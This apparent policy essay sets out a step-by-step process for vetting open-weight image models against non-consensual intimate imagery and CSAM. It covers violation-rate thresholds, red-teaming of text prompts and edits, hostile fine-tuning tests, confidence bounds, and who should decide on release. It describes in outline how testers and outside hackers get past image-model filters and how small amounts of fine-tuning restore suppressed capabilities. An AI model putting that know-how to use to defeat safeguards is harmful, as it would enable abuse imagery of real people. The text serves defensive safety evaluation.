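The choice of baseline also affects competition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models, or even the company's own. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* finds that developers still use different baselines, which could let total risk rise unnoticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave Google DeepMind a lower score for letting comparisons with competitors help justify a release. These papers are mainly about large general-purpose models, but their reasoning also applies to FLUX.2, because weaker safeguards in rival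 models made it look better by comparison.

Percentages can mislead here too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 1% increase in NCII could mean many more victims.

Comparison with existing tools is still necessary, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* criticizes most evaluations for making no systematic comparison. It also recommends that developers test again after certain changes.

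A fixed limit on the total harm from NCII is hard to set because the harm is already far above anything tolerable, so the limit would forbid every new image model, including one that nobody could misuse. It makes more sense to limit what each model will do, such as how often it undresses a real person after a set amount of hostile fine-tuning, and to keep that limit the same however badly other models perform.

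## A vetting process for image models, step by step

A research group should choose the limits for its image model before it has any test results, or it may pick limits that the model happens to meet. In the process below, the group sets two limits on the violation rate, the share of hostile attempts that produce an abusive picture. If the rate is below 0.1%, the group can publish the model's weights. If it is above 1%, the group keeps them private, even if other models do worse. If it is in between, the group compares its model with models that people can already download.

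The figures of 0.1% and 1% are only illustrations. In each test, the group compares them with the highest plausible rate given its results, so very little testing cannot produce a pass. The limits apply to sexual images of adults. For CSAM, one success by an authorised tester would stop the release.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define misuse, set limits, choose a comparison model | The group, with people who support victims | A dated document | No agreement on what counts as a violation |
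| 2. Screen and document the data | The group, with hash lists and classifiers from outside | Sources, thresholds, matches, share removed | Known abuse images still in the data when training starts |
| 3. Test with text prompts | Automated tools and outside red-teamers | Violation rate | A rate above 1% |
| 4. Test image editing | Outside red-teamers, with photographs of adults who have agreed | Violation rate for edits | A rate above 1% |
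| 5. Fine-tune the model and test again | The same testers, where lawful | Rate after fine-tuning, and the effort it took | A rate above 1% |
| 6. Choose the release level and licence | Someone with no stake in the model | A written decision | A rate between the limits, and no comparable open model |
| 7. Stage the release | The group | Logs from hosted use | A new attack that takes the rate above 1% |
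| 8. Monitor | The group and hosting platforms | Reports of abuse, searches for modified copies | Nothing, because the weights are public |

### Definitions and data

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) recommends defining each harm clearly and giving examples. With Grok, researchers had to decide whether a picture of a woman in a bikini was sexualised. A developer could define the harm to include any edit that undresses a real person without consent, even if it leaves them in a bikini. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public testing events, examines who gets to define a model's faults. Engineers shouldn't do it alone, because someone who supports victims may know, for example, that classmates can recognise a girl from her bedroom even when the picture hides her face.

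The comparison model should be the open model that an abuser would most likely use instead, which may be an old one with adapters.

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that developers avoid data sources known to contain abuse images, remove and report any they find, and record how they did so. It suggests that the model card state whether the data mixes pictures of children with adult sexual content, and if so, why. University groups often start from another developer's model and never see the original data. In that case, they should ask the developer for the same records and treat the model as unscreened if they get none.

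### Testing the checkpoints

Automated tools let testers try many prompts. In an example from Ofcom, a red team writes some prompts by hand and uses a language model to vary them until it has 10,000. Classifiers then check the results, though one developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content. People are better at finding new kinds of attack. The social media company Snap paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its image tools. Many of them knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

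Thorn recommends testing throughout development and using the results in further training, so that a prompt that worked on one version works less well on the next. The group should keep some attacks out of this training and use them only to test the final checkpoint. Otherwise, the final test may mostly measure how well the model has learned to resist familiar prompts.

Editing needs its own violation rate, which the combined figures for FLUX.2 did not provide. Editing also takes more work to test, since testers need suitable photographs as well as prompts.

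Step 5 needs a fixed amount of fine-tuning so that results are comparable. The testers could first train the model on ordinary pictures of pets, then spend 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer training it on 20 lawful nude pictures of adults. Hawkins and colleagues found that about this much training can be enough to make an adapter of one person. The testers should also record how much more training it takes to defeat the safeguards, since enough training would probably defeat any that exist today. They need legal advice before they start, because adapting a model to undress people can itself be an offence in England and Wales.

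Testing for CSAM is the most difficult part. Until a government authorises testers, a group can only test indirectly. Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content, including of a specific person, and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. If it does both easily and combines learned concepts well, it can probably produce CSAM. Almost every general image model can draw a child, so in practice the result depends mainly on whether the model can produce adult sexual content.

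Thorn also describes connecting the image model directly to a CSAM classifier, so that testers get a score without rendering an image. This would spare them from seeing the images, but it may not protect them from prosecution in the United States, where an attempt is itself a crime.

### Release and afterwards

If the rate falls between the two limits and no comparable open model exists, the group can offer the model as a hosted service, or remove the editing function and test again. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, favours licences that ban harmful uses. But it warns that these licences may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which could reduce investment in the safest models.

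Before publishing the weights, the group could run the model as a hosted service for, say, three months. Real users will try things that testers didn't think of. If a new kind of attack works, the group adds it to the test set and goes back to step 3.

Once the weights are public, the group can still delete its own copy, ask hosting sites to delete theirs, send those sites hashes of abusive versions, warn businesses that run the model, and supply better filters. A safer successor may help most if it also makes better pictures, because ordinary users and businesses will then have a reason to switch. Partnership on AI recommends deciding in advance when to stop hosting a model.

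### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 3,800 attempts and get no violations. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3800}$. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3800} \approx \frac{3}{3800} \approx 0.08\%$$

So with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 0.08%, or about 790 abusive images per million attempts. At that rate, an abuser would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,800 attempts, which would take a little over an hour at one image per second.

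The same formula gives the number of attempts a group needs. If there are no violations, 299 attempts are enough to show that the violation rate is below 1%, 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, and 29,956 to show that it is below 0.01%.

The calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attempts may also be less independent than they look. If the 3,800 prompts are small variations on 40 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only 40 attempts, and the upper limit is about 7%. Even with independent prompts, one kind of edit could succeed more often than the overall limit. If the 3,800 attempts cover four kinds of edit equally, each kind has only 950 attempts and an upper limit of 0.31%.

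### An invented model

Suppose a university group has trained Heron, an image model with 4 billion weights that can generate and edit pictures. The group has screened the data, and Heron has passed the text tests and the indirect tests for CSAM. In the editing test, 3,800 attempts produce no violations. The upper limit on the violation rate is therefore 0.08%, which is below the 0.1% threshold, so the unmodified model passes.

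The testers then fine-tune Heron on pictures of dogs and on the small set of nudes, and repeat the 3,800 edits. This time they get 19 violations, a rate of 0.5%, with an upper limit of about 0.73%. Heron is now between the two limits, and the decision depends on what else is available.

| Open model that people can already download | Decision on Heron's weights |
|---|---|
| None that edits faces as convincingly | Keep them private and offer a hosted model |
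| One of similar quality that fails at 5% without any fine-tuning | Publish them |
| One that fails at 5% but makes much poorer likenesses | Keep them private |

In the second case, an abuser who makes a million attempts with the rival model would get about 50,000 abusive images. Unmodified Heron would produce at most 790. Even after fine-tuning, Heron would probably produce about 5,000, so the abuser would have little reason to switch to Heron. In the third case, the abuser might switch anyway to get a more convincing picture.

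If the testers had found 60 violations after fine-tuning, or 1.6%, the group would keep the weights private in all three cases, even where a worse model is already public. Without a fixed upper limit, small increases in risk would again add up. The drawback is that some people would go on using the worse model.

Heron is also an optimistic example. Even with SHACE, which Li and colleagues designed to withstand fine-tuning, erased guns came back in up to 6% of plain requests. If nudity returns as easily, many current open models would exceed 1% in step 5. A group applying this process strictly might therefore publish few capable editing models until safeguards improve. It could still publish models that don't edit photographs or can't draw realistic people.

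### What the published guidance covers

The published guidance agrees on much of the early work and says little about the final decision.

| | Thorn | Ofcom | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | CSAM | Harm on online services | Open models in general |
| Training data | Remove CSAM, and keep children and adult sexual content apart in open models | Remove harmful data as one possible response to test results | Remove CSAM, keep children and adult sexual content apart, consider letting outsiders audit |
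| Repeated testing | Throughout development | After every major change | Before release, by the developer and outsiders |
| Testing after fine-tuning | Not specified | Warns of the risk but describes no test | Suggests fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible |
| What should stop a release | Ability to generate CSAM, unless the developer fixes the model or only hosts it | A threshold that the tester sets | No set threshold |
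| Number of attempts | Not specified | 10,000 in its example | Not specified |

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers the prevention of CSAM and NCII, along with testing and auditing. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report* lists filtering the training data first among the NIST report's recommendations.

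Thorn has the clearest stopping rule. It puts models that cannot generate CSAM in Category 1. Category 2a models generate it when asked, 2b models generate it unprompted, and 2c models have been optimised to generate it. A developer should not host a 2a or 2b model until the risk has been reduced. A developer that can't reduce the risk should keep the weights private and filter what users do. Nobody should host a 2c model.

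The trouble with this rule is that no number of failed attempts can prove that a model belongs in Category 1. Fine-tuning can also move a model from Category 1 to 2a, and Thorn doesn't say whether developers should classify a model before or after fine-tuning.

Ofcom tells testers to set thresholds and to be ready to cancel a release or limit it to a few trusted users, but it leaves the numbers to the testers. Partnership on AI deals most directly with open weights and repeats a suggestion that open models should meet "a higher bar" than closed ones, because developers can do less after release. None of the three explains how to calculate how much can be concluded from a clean test, or how to account for a worse model that is already public.

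The agreement on data and testing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thorn helped with much of the guidance. Thorn (2026) says it has worked with NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also led the creation of a working group at IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards. Thorn's *Safety by Design one year of progress* reports that the group voted in September 2025 to send a draft standard on child safety in generative AI to a ballot. IEEE's project page names the group's chair as Michael Simpson, and *Safety by Design* lists a Thorn author with the same name.

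Developers can also follow such guidance and still leave a large gap in their testing. Black Forest Labs reports that its safeguards include practices from Thorn, NIST and Ofcom, yet it released FLUX.2 without testing it after fine-tuning.

Following the guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a newer protocol, written with the AI Security Institute, that covers training, release and hosting. A month later, the British government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it would make the protocol mandatory. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, made no commitment but said that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

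### Who should judge

The developer now usually decides whether to release a model. It knows the model best and can fix it quickly. Some developers do hold back, and Petropoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. But a company loses sales by waiting, and a doctoral student may lose credit for a discovery. *Beyond the Binary* points out that without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

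A hired firm has skills that a small developer lacks, and its staff have no personal stake in the model. But the developer pays the firm and may not hire it again after a bad result, so the contract should fix the tests in advance and let the firm publish the violation rates whatever they are. Several developers could also pay into a fund whose managers choose the firm, which would further reduce each developer's influence over it.

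Child-protection charities know how offenders behave, and Britain may eventually authorise some of them to test for CSAM. They have conflicts of interest too. Thorn offers AI companies solutions and advice, and its guidance lists its own red-teaming service as a resource. The IWF campaigns for a law to make safety by design compulsory, and Black Forest Labs is one of its members. A charity would also suffer a lot if it approved a model that people then used for abuse, but would lose little by rejecting a harmless one. It may be too cautious as a result, especially since its job is to protect children, not to weigh the value of open research.

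A conference or journal has influence over academics that a charity lacks. It could refuse papers that come without a vetting report, just as many journals refuse medical studies without ethics approval. But reviewers are mostly unpaid, they read the paper rather than test the model, and the weights are often online before they see it. Editors also want important papers, and the one they most want may describe the most capable model. A conference is better suited to checking that someone competent did the tests than to judging the model.

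The state can authorise tests that would otherwise be illegal and can enforce a refusal, but it also has more power to misuse than any other judge. A government may favour companies from its own country or keep its criteria secret, as the United States has done with its review of language models. It may also take so long that a small group runs out of money.

Separating testing from deciding would probably work best. An authorised body could test for CSAM, and a hired firm or shared service could run the other tests. Someone outside the project, such as a university ethics board, would then apply the limits the group wrote down in step 1. Publishing the limits and results would give the board less room to favour its own university.

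### The burden on a university group

Ofcom estimated the work involved in a first red-teaming exercise, using the hypothetical example of a large social network testing a chatbot for content about eating disorders. The exercise would take 143 person-days, or almost seven months of work for one person. Of these, 50 would be for ten technologists to run the test for a week. At $500 per person-day, the total would be about $72,000. This leaves out computing and the cost of fixing any problems the test finds. Ofcom expects later exercises to be cheaper.

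Testing Heron would take little computing. Text prompts, edits, edits after fine-tuning and the comparison model would each need 3,800 attempts, or 15,200 pictures in total. At five seconds per picture, one graphics chip could make them in about 21 hours. Labelling would take about 84 hours if two people each spent ten seconds on every picture. One expert told Ofcom that reviewers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours, so the group would need at least five labellers. Some of them would have to look at very unpleasant pictures, and Thorn recommends psychological support for people who do this work.

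That is a lot of work for a professor with three students, and most university models don't need it. A model that draws galaxies or microscope slides could skip nearly everything after step 2. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* sorts models partly by whether they go far beyond the current state of the art or use exceptional computing power. Those criteria could miss a small model that is very good at editing faces. Developers of image models would do better to ask whether the model can draw realistic people, edit photographs or produce nudity. They could find out with about 300 attempts at each and do the full test only if the model succeeds.

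Shared test services would help groups whose models need the full process. A national institute could keep secret prompts and photographs of adults who have agreed to their use, and employ trained labellers. A group would upload a checkpoint and get back a violation rate. The institute would have to change its prompts regularly, since developers would learn to train against them, and protect the unreleased weights from theft. Britain's AI Security Institute already offers a platform called Inspect, with prompt collections and code for automated tests.

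A group could also publish its paper first and the weights some months later. It would get credit for the discovery while the tests continued, though another group might copy the method and release a model without testing it. Or it could offer structured access, if the university can pay for the server. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers of high-risk models might eventually give weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

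### Whether vetting favours large firms

Google could easily spare 143 person-days, but a start-up with four employees might miss its chance to release a model. A large firm can also hire lawyers, negotiate with regulators and help to write the rules. Amazon's AI division, Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai all contributed to *Safety by Design*. If vetting became compulsory, small developers might give up on open models and build on models sold by large firms, leaving fewer open models for independent researchers to examine.

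One reply is that the burden depends on how the vetting is designed. Ofcom notes that one person can run a small red-teaming exercise, and a free test service would remove much of the advantage larger developers have. Training a capable image model from scratch is also expensive, so a group that can afford it can probably afford to test it. The complaint is much stronger for people who fine-tune existing models, because they may spend only a few dollars on training and could never pay for a full test. They would need a free automatic check, perhaps from the site that hosts their file.

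Exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake. Stable Diffusion came from a university research group and a start-up. A woman whose former partner makes a fake nude picture of her suffers the same harm whether the model came from Google or from three students. The test should therefore depend on what the model can do, and public money should help developers who can't pay for the test.

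Vetting could also help small developers. A business has little reason to trust an open model from an unknown laboratory, and an independent test result would provide one. This works only if large firms have to publish their results too. Otherwise, customers may trust the familiar name, and the small laboratory will have paid for a test that its largest competitors skipped.
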